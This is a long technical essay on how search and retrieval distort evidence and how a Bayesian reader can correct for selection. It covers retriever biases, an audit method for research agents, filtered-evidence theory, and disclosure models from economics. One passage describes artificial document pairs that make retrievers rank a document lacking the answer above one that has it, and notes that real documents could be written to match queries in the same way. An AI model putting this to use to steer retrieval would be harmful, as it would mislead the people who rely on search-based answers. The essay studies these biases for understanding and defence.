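The wording of a query often reflects what the searcher already thinks. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A rater who did not know the hypothesis judged 9% to 34% of the terms, depending on the topic, to lean one way. The lean correlated weakly with the searcher's prior belief (0.13 to 0.24).

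Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, beliefs after the search differed in the direction of the assigned phrase, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. To check whether the phrase alone swayed people, they gave 251 people different phrases about caffeine but secretly showed everyone the same results. Beliefs did not differ detectably, so the difference in the main studies came from what the searches returned. In another study, 52% of people who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

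When the researchers asked about motives, only between 5% and 11% of participants said they had been trying to confirm what they believed. In a small study of 130 people, those who ran a second search kept as much of their original belief as those who ran one. Showing results for a balanced query alongside results for the searcher's own did shift beliefs, and people found the mixture just as useful and relevant.

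A Bayesian reader whose query leans towards a claim counts the prior twice. The prior odds already include that leaning, but the query also makes the retriever return passages that match it, and the reader multiplies their likelihood ratios into the odds as if they were fresh evidence. The same problem can arise with agents that search repeatedly, since the model writes the queries. The size of the effect in people is uncertain. Leung and Urminsky compared 751 people who either used their own search terms about caffeine or had to use a balanced one. For each point of difference in prior belief, beliefs after the search differed by 0.64 points in the first group and 0.55 in the second. Most of the persistence of prior beliefs therefore remained when everyone used the same search term.

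When a system answers with a language model, the wording of a query can affect both which passages are retrieved and how the model reads them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared health questions whose phrasing agreed with the truth, was neutral, or went against it. Answers were most often right when the phrasing agreed with the truth and least often right when it went against it. This order also held when the model received a single document, so part of the effect probably comes from how the model reads, not from what the retriever selects.

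A slanted query doesn't always change the top results much. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) traces one claim through a fact-checking system that searched with favourable, unfavourable and neutral texts. The favourable and neutral searches returned the same top three items, and the unfavourable search shared two of them. The lists differed more further down, and so did the verdicts: the system rated the evidence as conflicting with the favourable text, but correctly rejected the claim with the other two.

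### Preferences for a kind of document

A retriever may also favour certain kinds of document regardless of what they say about the claim. The weights stay correct if the favoured kind is right as often as the rest. Otherwise, a reader who uses the error rates of the whole collection is using the wrong ones. Suppose that people wrote half the documents in a collection, and that these support a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. Machines wrote the other half, which support it 60% and 40% of the time. The rates for the whole collection are then 70% and 30%, and five supporting passages drawn from it at random favour the claim by 69 to 1. If the retriever returns only human-written passages, the ratio rises to 4⁵, or 1,024, and if it returns only machine-written ones, it falls to 1.5⁵, or about 8.

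Training is one source of these preferences. People label some passages as relevant to a query and leave most of the collection unjudged, and training raises the scores of the labelled passages relative to others. Any other feature that distinguishes the labelled passages can then affect the score too. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, showed this by adding the meaningless marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on these data were worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the marker. BM25, a standard keyword formula that does not learn from such labels, was unaffected.

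Valentini and colleagues then looked for natural versions of the artificial marker in three leading retrievers. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a document's vector, without any query, whether annotators had labelled the document relevant. On one set of Wikipedia documents, it scored a relevant document above an unjudged one about 93% of the time, though on some scientific collections it did no better than chance. To see whether this affected rankings, they paired 1,000 high-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs with low-scoring ones of similar length, vocabulary and density of names, and had a language model write four queries for each paragraph. All three retrievers ranked the high-scoring paragraphs substantially better for their own queries, and the gap was much smaller for BM25. The favoured texts tended to be self-contained overviews of mainstream topics, while the others were more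 often fragments, technical details or practical instructions. The association in real documents remained after matching, but the study established cause and effect only for the artificial marker.

Where the evidence sits in a document also affects whether a retriever finds it. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight models on about 41,000 examples each, with the answer at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly across the three. In every case the model became best at finding evidence where the training data had put it. When the evidence came early, one model scored 0.67 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1 after training on answers at the beginning, and 0.42 after training on answers at the end. When the evidence came late, the scores were 0.41 and 0.70.

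Training retrievers evenly across evidence positions reduced their sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% compared with the worst one-sided training. But developers who choose models by their scores on standard tests may not see the benefit. On three such tests, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.39 and evenly trained models 0.35, because in two of the tests the evidence is mostly early in the passage. If authors tend to state a claim first and its exceptions later, a retriever that favours beginnings will overlook the exceptions.

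Fayyaz and colleagues measured several retriever preferences using 250 queries and pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Retrievers favoured short documents, early evidence, repeated names and exact matches. These features could outweigh the presence of an answer. When asked who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, retrievers favoured a text that repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews over one that named the publisher among sentences about a Nigerian town. When a document without the answer had all the favoured features, even the best models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. These pairs were artificial and designed to be difficult, but someone could write real documents to match a query in the same way.

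Rewording the query helps less than the main result of *Masking or Mitigating?* suggests. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the queries and found that the *t*-statistics for these four preferences fell by 54% on average. Of 24 combinations of retriever and preference, the number that were statistically significant fell from 21 to 13. But the *t*-statistic is the average difference in scores divided by its uncertainty. They found that simple rewriting worked by making the scores more variable, which lowers *t* even if the average preference stays the same.

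### Machine-written text

Early studies reported that retrievers generally prefer text written by language models to human text with the same meaning. Two 2026 studies attribute this preference largely to training. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections of human passages and machine rewrites of them. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine rewrites in all 70 retriever-collection pairs, although a few of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight showed no consistent preference.

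In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of queries and labelled passages. One retriever, Contriever, favoured human-written text on both test collections before this training and LLM-generated text on both afterwards. Huang and colleagues found that three retrievers shifted in the same direction.

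The two studies differ on what the retrievers learn. Huang and colleagues found that passages labelled relevant, like machine-written ones, are more predictable to a language model than other passages. But predictability correlated only very weakly with retrieval scores, no more strongly than 0.033. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability as a retriever might, and found that it agreed with relevance hardly more often than chance. Predictable wording therefore seems to explain at most a small part of the preference for machine text. Huang and colleagues cut the average preference by 33% to 90%, depending on the retriever, by removing the component of each passage's vector that distinguishes machine text from human text.

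The preference for machine-written text is consistent but not large. For each of the five label-trained retrievers, machine-written text filled about 55% of the top five places on average, weighted by rank, and human text filled 45%. In the example with two kinds of document, that would reduce the ratio for five supporting passages from 69 to about 55. A preference for one side of the question can reduce it much further.

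### Several copies of one source

The figure of 69 to 1 also depends on the five passages being independent. If four of them copy the first, they add nothing to its ratio of 2.33, and belief rises from 50% to 70% instead of 99%. Two independent sources would give a ratio of 5.4 and three would give 12.7, however many passages repeat them.

Ranking by similarity tends to retrieve copies together. A near-duplicate has nearly the same vector as the original, so it gets nearly the same score and ranks close to it, which may push a different passage out of the top five. Several passages cut from one document can have the same effect.

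Xion and Nejdl's results give some idea of how often a search returns both versions of a passage when a collection contains two versions of everything. In one set of queries, each had a single correct passage, in a human and a machine version. The trained Contriever ranked one of the two versions first for 58% of queries, and its scores for the top five imply that both versions were there for at least 36%. A reader who counted them separately would have mistaken a passage and its rewrite for two sources that agreed.

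Some systems try to remove such repetition by choosing passages one at a time and penalising those that resemble earlier choices. In the method that Chen and Choi tested, called maximal marginal relevance, the next passage is the one with the highest value of

λ · Sim₁(*D*, *Q*) − (1 − λ) · max Sim₂(*D*, *D*ⱼ)

Sim₁ is the match to the query, Sim₂ is the similarity to a passage *D*ⱼ already chosen, and λ sets the balance between them. The method increased coverage of different views in four of eight combinations of retriever and collection, by at most 9.5%, and reduced it in the other four. The share of passages that expressed any relevant view fell in all eight. Chen and Choi suggest that passages can differ in wording without differing in viewpoint.

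When weighing evidence, similar wording is an unreliable sign that passages share an origin. Two newspapers can rewrite the same press release so thoroughly that both versions survive the penalty. The method may also discard real corroboration when two laboratories reach the same result independently but describe it in almost the same words. Wu's discount for correlated sources avoids this problem only if the reader knows where each passage got its information.

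## Can a reader correct for the selection rule?

A reader who knows the selection rule can include it in Bayes' rule. If a retriever is nine times as likely to pick any given supporting passage as any given opposing one, each supporting passage in the earlier example gets a likelihood ratio of 1.20 instead of 2.33. But the reader also needs to know how common supporting documents would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Statisticians often settle for estimating what the whole collection contains from the part that the search returned.

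### Weighting by the chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose a collection holds 30 supporting and 70 opposing documents, and the retriever is nine times as likely to draw any given supporting document as any given opposing one. Then 340 draws with replacement will produce about 270 supporting documents and 70 opposing ones. Counting each supporting document as one-ninth reduces the 270 to 30 and restores the true proportions.

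The method works poorly with only a few documents. In five draws, all five passages support the claim 32% of the time, and then there is no opposing passage to give extra weight to. With one opposing passage, the weighted proportions are 4 to 9, which puts support at 31%, close to the truth. With two, they are 3 to 18, or 14%. So the estimate jumps from 100% to 31% to 14% depending on one or two lucky finds. A standard measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

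*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where *w* is each document's weight. Four passages of weight 1 and one of weight 9 give 169/85, so the five carry about as much information as two equally weighted ones.

Weighting also fails if the probabilities are wrong. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies what happens to tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful when researchers keep only the questions the model answered correctly. The researchers estimated each question's chance of selection from its number of steps. The true score over all questions was 50.7%, but weighting the selected ones gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the gap caused by selection. A more flexible estimate of the probabilities removed 34%. The largest weight was 3.83, so a few very large weights can't explain the failure. More likely, the number of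 steps misses much of what distinguishes the questions the model gets right.

### An audit of research agents

Correcting for selection is easier with search software, because it can record the probability of each choice when it makes the choice. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such records to audit "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly, read what they find and write a report with citations. What an agent reads early affects what it searches for next, which documents it opens and when it stops. An agent may read mostly one side of a question and still write a report in which every citation is accurate.

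The audit begins by fixing a candidate pool, the set of *N* documents from which the search could have drawn. Each document has a score *Y* between −1 and +1 for the direction and strength of its evidence. The target is the average score of the whole pool:

θ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *Y*ᵢ

The method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), estimates this average from the documents that the agent actually read. First, a statistical model predicts every document's score from features available before the search. The prediction for a document is *m*, and the average prediction for the pool is *m̄*. CESS then uses the documents read to correct the prediction:

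θ̂ = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σₜ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* · *p*ₜ · *s*ₜ)

Here *K* is the maximum number of rounds, and the sum runs over the rounds that took place. *Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ is the prediction error for the document chosen in round *t*, *p*ₜ is the probability of the agent choosing that document, and *s*ₜ is the probability that the search reaches round *t*. The estimate is the average prediction plus a weighted average of the errors, with more weight on unlikely finds.

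Xiao and colleagues prove that θ̂ equals the pool's average in expectation under two assumptions. The recorded probabilities must be the ones the software used, and every document and every round must have had some chance of being reached. The predictions can be poor, as long as the model makes them before the search. When a document with selection probability *p* is selected, it contributes its error divided by *Np*. Because this happens in a fraction *p* of searches, the document contributes its error divided by *N* on average, whatever the value of *p*.

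An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in a single search. Suppose two documents in a pool of ten score +1 and eight score −1, for a true average of −0.6. The agent reads one document, choosing each supporting one with probability 0.3 and each opposing one with probability 0.05, and the model predicts 0 for everything. If the agent reads a supporting document, the estimate is 1/(10 × 0.3), or +0.33. If it reads an opposing one, the estimate is −1/(10 × 0.05), or −2, which is outside the scale. These average out to 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.6, as the theorem requires. But the mean absolute error is 1.12, the same as if the agent had used the document's own score as the estimate.

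Shrinkage keeps only a fraction λ of the correction:

θ̂(CESS) = *m̄* + λ(θ̂ − *m̄*)

with any result beyond −1 or +1 cut back to the end of the scale. In the ten-document example, λ = 0.3 gives estimates of +0.1 and −0.6. Their average is −0.18, so the method is now biased, but the typical error falls to 0.42. In practice, nobody knows the best λ in advance, and Xiao and colleagues chose it using separate questions.

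### What the correction achieved

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews. Each question had its own pool of candidate studies, about 16 on average. A study's score was the probability that it reported a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. Two language models each searched for four rounds under three conditions, with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. A second test used Open Deep Research, a publicly available agent, on 36 debate claims from the PERSPECTRUM collection, and estimated each pool's average from the first two documents the agent chose.

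| Estimate | MS2: average error | MS2: change when the order is reversed | Public agent: average error | Public agent: change when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On MS2, the correction without shrinkage did worse than no correction. Four documents are too few for the weights to average out, as in the ten-document example. Keeping a little over half of the correction made the error 9% lower than that of the uncorrected average and made the result depend less on which studies came first.

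The gains were much larger with the public agent, at 60% for error and 87% for dependence on order, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction. Using the prediction alone, and ignoring what the agent read, would have given an error of 0.240, compared with 0.229 for CESS. In longer searches of the same collection, of up to ten rounds, CESS had an error of 0.31 and the uncorrected average 0.41. Moving the uncorrected average three-quarters of the way towards the average for other questions is a cruder method, but it did better than both, with an error of 0.24. CESS also misjudged which side the evidence favoured, or whether it was neutral, in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the uncorrected average.

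Xiao and colleagues also repeated the ten-round calculation without the selection probabilities, changing nothing else. The error barely changed, but the dependence on order rose from 0.16 to 0.43. In these searches, including them made the answer more stable but not more accurate. This stability is still useful if someone else controls the order in which an agent sees documents.

Successfully corrected estimates can't show how much a search system's ranking influences the evidence an agent finds. Suppose one ranking leads an agent to documents that average +0.5, and another leads it to documents that average −0.3, so the choice of ranking shifts the average by 0.8. A successful correction moves both figures to the pool's average. The difference between them disappears, and comparing the corrected figures would wrongly suggest that the ranking had no influence. Xiao and colleagues prove more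 generally that if an estimate has the same expected value under every search policy, comparing two such estimates can't reveal a real effect of changing the policy.

Measuring the effect takes an experiment. In 4,800 further runs, Xiao and colleagues varied whether the agent chose the documents or they were drawn uniformly at random, and whether the agent ended the search or it stopped after ten rounds. The effect of letting the agent choose was fairly repeatable for a given question, but the difference between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with it (rank correlation 0.24 to 0.27).

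Even a perfect correction recovers only the average of the candidate pool, which can differ from the truth. If the pool consists of a company's press releases, the correction recovers what the company claims in them on average. If one study appears in the pool four times, the plain average counts it four times, although the method lets the auditor set other weights beforehand. The average also isn't the probability that a claim is true. Learning that 70% of a pool supports a claim helps a reader only as far as the reader knows how often such a majority would arise if the claim were false.

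### Documents that the search could never reach

An ordinary retriever violates the second assumption of CESS. It returns the same top five passages every time, so those have a selection probability of 1 and all others have a probability of 0. Weighting can't correct for the passages that are never selected, because it would have to divide by zero.

The reader can still work out limits. Let ρ be the share of the pool that the search could never reach, and θ₊ the average score of the rest. The average for the whole pool is then

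θ* = (1 − ρ) · θ₊ + ρ · *u*

where *u* is the unknown average of the unreachable documents. Since *u* must lie between −1 and +1, θ* must lie between (1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ. If 40% of the documents are unreachable and the rest average +0.5, the reachable part contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the rest could add or subtract up to 0.4. The pool's average is therefore somewhere from −0.1 to +0.7. Without further assumptions, nobody can narrow this range, because the unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score +1.

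The range is 2ρ wide, so even a moderate unreachable share can leave the reader unsure which way the pool leans. If the reachable documents average +0.5, the reader can be sure that the pool leans towards the claim only if less than a third of it is unreachable. Even if every reachable document scored +1, the unreachable share would have to be below half. When Xiao and colleagues made document choice deterministic in a simulation, an average of 3.6% of the documents remained reachable. The ranges contained the true average in all 16,000 cases, but a range for a pool with 3.6% reachable covers 96% of the scale.

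A reader who knows something about the missing documents can get a more useful answer. In the example with 40% unreachable, a reader who is sure that those documents average at least −0.25 can raise the lower limit from −0.1 to +0.2. Another option is to change the search so that it sometimes picks lower-ranked documents at random and records each document's chance of being picked. This makes the results somewhat less relevant, and the chance must not be too small. When Xiao and colleagues reduced it to a few in a million for some documents, their tuning procedure dropped the correction entirely and used only the prediction.

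A reader who only partly knows the selection rule can still put bounds on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the reader knows only that the retriever is between 1.5 and 9 times as likely to pick a supporting passage as an opposing one. In the earlier example, five supporting passages then favour the claim by at least 2.5 to 1 and at most 31 to 1. A reader who started at even odds should now give the claim a probability between 72% and 97%, and can act on any conclusion that holds across that range.

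### When the rule is unknown

If the reader knows nothing about the rule, the same approach can give a range too wide to use. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, give the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it perfectly. If a patient's result is missing and results go missing at random, the patient is still 99% likely to be healthy. But that probability would be 0 if only positive results went missing, and 1 if only negative ones did, so without knowing why the result is missing, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

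De Cooman and Zaffalon treat Monty Hall in the same way. The contestant has picked door 1 and the host has opened door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 with unknown probability *q*. The probability that the car is behind door 1 is then *q*/(1 + *q*), which runs from 0 to 1/2 as *q* runs from 0 to 1. Switching is therefore always at least as good as staying. If the host might also have opened no door, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and the contestant has no reason to prefer switching or staying. Like Grünwald and Halpern, they conclude that someone who knows nothing about the rule can justify naive updating only if the report overlaps with no other possible report.

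Others want a single number. Van Ommen and colleagues treat updating as a game between a quizmaster and a contestant. The quizmaster chooses the selection rule to make prediction as hard as possible, and the contestant chooses probabilities to keep the worst expected penalty as low as possible. One common penalty, logarithmic loss, is −log₂ of the probability the contestant gave to the true outcome. It is 1 for a probability of 1/2 and infinite for a probability of 0.

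Suppose the contestant in Monty Hall gives door 1 the probability *x* whichever door the host opens. The car is behind door 1 a third of the time, so the expected penalty is

−(1/3) log₂ *x* − (2/3) log₂(1 − *x*)

The host's habits don't appear in this formula, so he cannot increase the penalty. It is lowest at *x* = 1/3, where it equals 0.918, while the naive answer of 1/2 always gives a penalty of 1. A contestant who assumes the host always opens door 3 when he can takes a bigger risk. If the assumption is right, the best predictions have an average penalty of only 0.667. But they give door 1 zero probability when door 2 opens, so if the host has no such habit, the expected penalty is infinite.

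The cautious answer to Monty Hall is therefore the familiar one, and the contestant can reach it without assuming that the host tosses a fair coin or is hostile. Van Ommen and colleagues remark that real senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper, for example, wants sales, and a company wants to look good. Imagining a hostile sender is a way to find predictions with a guaranteed limit on the expected penalty, whatever the real sender is doing.

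The right amount of caution can depend on how the reader measures error. Consider a variant of Monty Hall in which two doors, each half as likely to hide the car, replace one of the original three. The four doors then have probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the host reports either that the car is behind one of the first two doors or that it is behind one of the last three. After the first report, door 2 gets a probability of 33% under logarithmic loss and 38% under a penalty based on squared errors. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that, for a large class of penalties, such disagreements can't arise if every report leaves only two possibilities open or if every report rules out exactly one, and the original Monty Hall problem meets both conditions.

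This approach has a serious weakness for retrieved documents, because it can lead the reader to ignore everything the search returns. If the search could have returned the same five passages whether or not the claim was true, the worst possible selection rule is one that returns them in both cases. Under that rule the passages carry no information, so the cautious reader keeps the prior. This protects the reader against every selection rule. To learn anything from the passages, though, the reader needs some limit on what the search could have shown if the claim were false. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, the host's choice gives something away because he can't open the door with the car.

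### Reasoning about every possible speaker

A Bayesian would normally deal with an unknown rule by giving each possible rule a probability. Return to the speaker who reports that coin flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that this speaker picked three flips at random in advance or that the speaker names every head. The first rule on its own gives a likelihood ratio of 8 for a heads-biased coin, and the second gives 1/16. To combine them, the reader averages the probability of the report over both rules, for each type of coin:

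- heads-biased coin: half of (1/120)(8/27) + (8/27)(1/3)⁷
- tails-biased coin: half of (1/120)(1/27) + (1/27)(2/3)⁷

The ratio of the first to the second is 1.05, so a reader who began at even odds ends at 51%.

This method needs a list of possible rules. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that if the list is long enough, no computer can carry out the calculation. He imagines a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker and who meets four conditions:

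- *Rich hypotheses.* For any list of statements that a program could generate, the listener gives some probability, however small, to the speaker reciting that list.
- *Belief in honesty.* The listener is certain that whatever the speaker says is true.
- *Minimal consistency.* The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- *Computable beliefs.* A program could calculate any of the listener's probabilities as accurately as anyone wished.

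Demski concludes that no listener can meet all four. A program can list the theorems of ordinary arithmetic one after another, so the listener gives some probability to the speaker reciting exactly that list. If the speaker does so, other hypotheses make wrong predictions, and the probability of this one climbs towards 1. Once it passes 90%, the listener thinks the speaker will probably state every theorem eventually, including those that nobody has proved yet. Since the speaker says only true things, the listener must already believe each theorem with a probability of at least 90%. By minimal consistency, the negation of each theorem gets at most 10%.

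But then a program could sort the statements of arithmetic into two groups by calculating the listener's probabilities. Every provable statement would go into the high-probability group and every refutable one into the low-probability group, while the rest could go into either. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if arithmetic is consistent. So the four conditions can't all hold.

In the proof, the speaker follows a simple program, and the correct hypothesis is on the listener's list. But the listener can't compute everything that follows from that hypothesis, because the reason for one statement may depend on all the statements still to come. A listener could avoid this problem by taking each statement as a bare fact, without asking why the speaker made it, but that would be naive updating.

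Allowing for mistakes doesn't help much either. Suppose the listener gives anything the speaker says a 90% chance of being true, regardless of the conversation so far. Each theorem still gets a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the sorting works as before. The consistency condition is already very weak. A stronger one, such as believing everything that follows from one's other beliefs, would make the listener uncomputable even without a speaker.

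One objection is that nobody in practice listens to an endless recital of theorems. Demski's post acknowledged that it had no practical case in which Bayes' rule breaks down. A reply on LessWrong, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, proposes one with two camps of news sources. Each camp tries to persuade the reader and contains sources of unknown reliability. A reader who comes to believe either camp will judge most of its sources reliable and most of the other camp's unreliable, which reinforces the belief.

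This resembles the circularity in RA-RAG's cross-checking, but it doesn't show that Bayes' rule fails. If the two camps are symmetrical, the rule gives each an even chance of being right, which seems correct. A commenter on that reply asked for a mathematical statement and proof of the supposed impossibility, and pointed out that readers can often check the reporting against the text of a law, a court ruling or a scientific paper. Suppose one camp is right about disputed facts 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which is which. Confirming a single disputed fact in an original document moves the odds from even to 9 to 1 in favor of the camp that reported it.

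Demski's argument also doesn't apply to finite problems. With three doors, ten coin flips or a fixed pool of studies, the number of possible reports is finite, and a program can in principle work through them all. A reader facing an open-ended source can give up the first condition and consider only a short list of selection rules, as most practical methods do, but the true rule may not be on the list. If the speaker in the coin example was naming the first three heads and then stopping, the correct probability of a heads bias is 11%, but a reader who considered only the other two rules would still put it at 51%.

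## What can be learned from an author who shows only favourable evidence?

A reader who can't see a selection rule may still be able to infer it from what the selector wants. A strategic author chooses what to publish, and how, for its effect on the reader's belief. Economists have studied such authors most closely in the case of disclosure, where anyone can check the author's evidence, and the author can withhold some of it but can't falsify it. A company with audited accounts is roughly in this position, and so is a salesman whose product the buyer can try. Claims that nobody can check raise different problems.

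### Why silence can give everything away

Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and every seller holds a certificate that proves which. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If no seller showed a certificate, every product would sell for the average, 2.5, so sellers of qualities 3 and 4 would earn more by showing theirs. Once they do, buyers will pay only 1.5 for a product without a certificate, because its quality must be 1 or 2. Sellers of quality 2 then gain by showing their certificates too, and buyers correctly conclude that any seller who doesn't show one has quality 1.

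Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, introduced this argument, which economists call unravelling. In Milgrom's example, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may describe them as vaguely as he likes, as long as what he says is true, but vagueness doesn't help him. If he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it barely meets the standard, because a salesman with better data would have named a higher one.

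The proof relies on the salesman always being able to reveal all the data. He therefore never gives a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would, so the buyer's opinion is never too low. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is right on average, so any opinions that are too high must be balanced by others that are too low. Since none are too low, the buyer's opinion must always be exactly what the data justify.

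Unravelling depends on the buyer paying attention to the salesman's reports. Milgrom points out another stable arrangement, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He rules it out because a buyer who received precise and relevant data would have no reason to ignore them.

The author must also gain from being believed. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) discusses a shopper who can prove to a monopolist how much she is willing to pay. If she does, the monopolist charges exactly that much and she gains nothing from the purchase. She has no reason to distinguish herself from other shoppers, so concealment can last.

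### Authors who may have nothing to show

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of documents seldom can. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the earnings. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one who has nothing to report.

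Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the author has no evidence half the time. Let *T* be the quality at which an author with evidence is indifferent between showing and hiding it. Half of all authors are silent because they have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share *T*/2 are silent because their evidence is worse than *T*, and their average quality is *T*/2. The average quality behind silence is therefore

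(1/2 · 1/2 + *T*/2 · *T*/2) / (1/2 + *T*/2) = (1 + *T*²) / (2 + 2*T*)

An author at the threshold is rated *T* for showing the evidence and the average quality of silent authors for hiding it. Setting the two equal gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Authors with evidence below 0.41 stay silent, and readers rate all silent authors at 0.41. About 29% of silent authors are hiding something. Those with the worst evidence gain, while authors with no evidence lose because their average quality is 0.5.

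If the chance of having no evidence is *p*, the same steps give *T* = √*p*/(1 + √*p*). At *p* = 1%, the threshold is 0.09, so even a small doubt about whether an author has evidence lets those with the worst 9% of evidence hide it. At *p* = 90%, the threshold is 0.49, and readers learn almost nothing from silence. A cost of disclosure also keeps bad news hidden. If every author has evidence but showing it costs 0.1, those below 0.2 stay silent, because silence is then worth 0.1, the same as an author at 0.2 would have left after the cost.

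A reader doesn't have to know the threshold in advance. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes that the author's policy in this model is the one that makes silence worth least. A reader who interpreted silence as pessimistically as any possible policy allows would therefore also arrive at 0.41. When the search rule was unknown, such extreme caution led to ignoring all evidence. Here it gives the correct answer, because the author's motive and the chance that there was no evidence limit what silence could mean.

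Real managers, though, often publish bad news, and Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often they do. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear being sued for keeping quiet. An author who will never need the reader's trust again has neither reason to disclose bad news. It would also take experiments to find out whether readers draw the right conclusion from silence.

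### A review that leaves out contrary studies

Suppose a review article cites five studies in favour of a claim and none against it. As with the five sources in the first example, each study favours the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the author had only these five studies, they favour the claim by 1,024 to 1. If the author had ten studies and left out five contrary ones, the ten together have a ratio of 1, so they don't support the claim at all. Each omitted contrary study divides the ratio by 4.

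The reader needs to know how many studies the author had. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the author had five studies or ten, whether or not the claim is true, and that the author would cite every favourable study and no others. The chance of seeing exactly five favourable studies is then as follows.

| Studies the author had | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
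| 5 | 0.3277 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0264 | 0.0264 |
| Average of the two | 0.1771 | 0.0134 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.1771/0.0134, or about 13. This raises a claim with a prior probability of 1% to 12%, whereas naive updating would raise it to 91%. Honest authors are also affected. If an author had only five studies, all favourable, the correct ratio would be 1,024, but the reader will still use 13 unless the author can prove that there were no others. A public register of studies would help this author as much as the reader.

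A retrieved passage that cites no contrary studies may come from a review that discusses them two pages later, so a reader needs to see the whole document before treating the omission as the author's choice.

### Trimming a large body of data

An author with a handful of studies can drop everything unfavourable, but doing so looks odd in a file of thousands of records, where some failures are normal. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies authors who have so much data that the proportions in their full dataset reveal the truth, and who can discard any records but can't invent them. Gao shows that such an author's best policy is to discard records until the rest have the proportions that would be expected if the truth were more favourable.

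In one of Gao's examples, an algorithm that forecasts rain is either good or poor. Suppose the seller of a poor algorithm has 900 records.

| Outcome | All 900 records of the poor algorithm | The 600 records shown |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry, stayed dry | 360 | 360 |
| Forecast rain, it rained | 180 | 120 |
| Forecast rain, stayed dry | 270 | 60 |
| Forecast dry, it rained | 90 | 60 |

The right-hand column has exactly the proportions that a good algorithm would produce: 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The seller has discarded some successes and kept some failures. Correct dry forecasts limit how much the seller can show, because they make up 60% of a good algorithm's record but only 40% of a poor one's. The seller of a poor algorithm therefore needs 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much data to produce the same record. In Gao's model, only this largest ratio between the two sets of proportions matters.

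The reader can learn nothing from the proportions, since both kinds of seller show the same ones, but can learn from the amount of data. In Gao's example, the reader starts at even odds that the algorithm is good and expects middling amounts of data to be the most common. A file less than a third of the largest possible size lowers the probability of a good algorithm to 31%, while one half the largest size raises it to 57%. A file two-thirds of the largest size or more proves the algorithm is good, because a seller of a poor one would have less than that left after trimming even the largest possible dataset. A large file is persuasive here even though good algorithms don't generate more data than poor ones.

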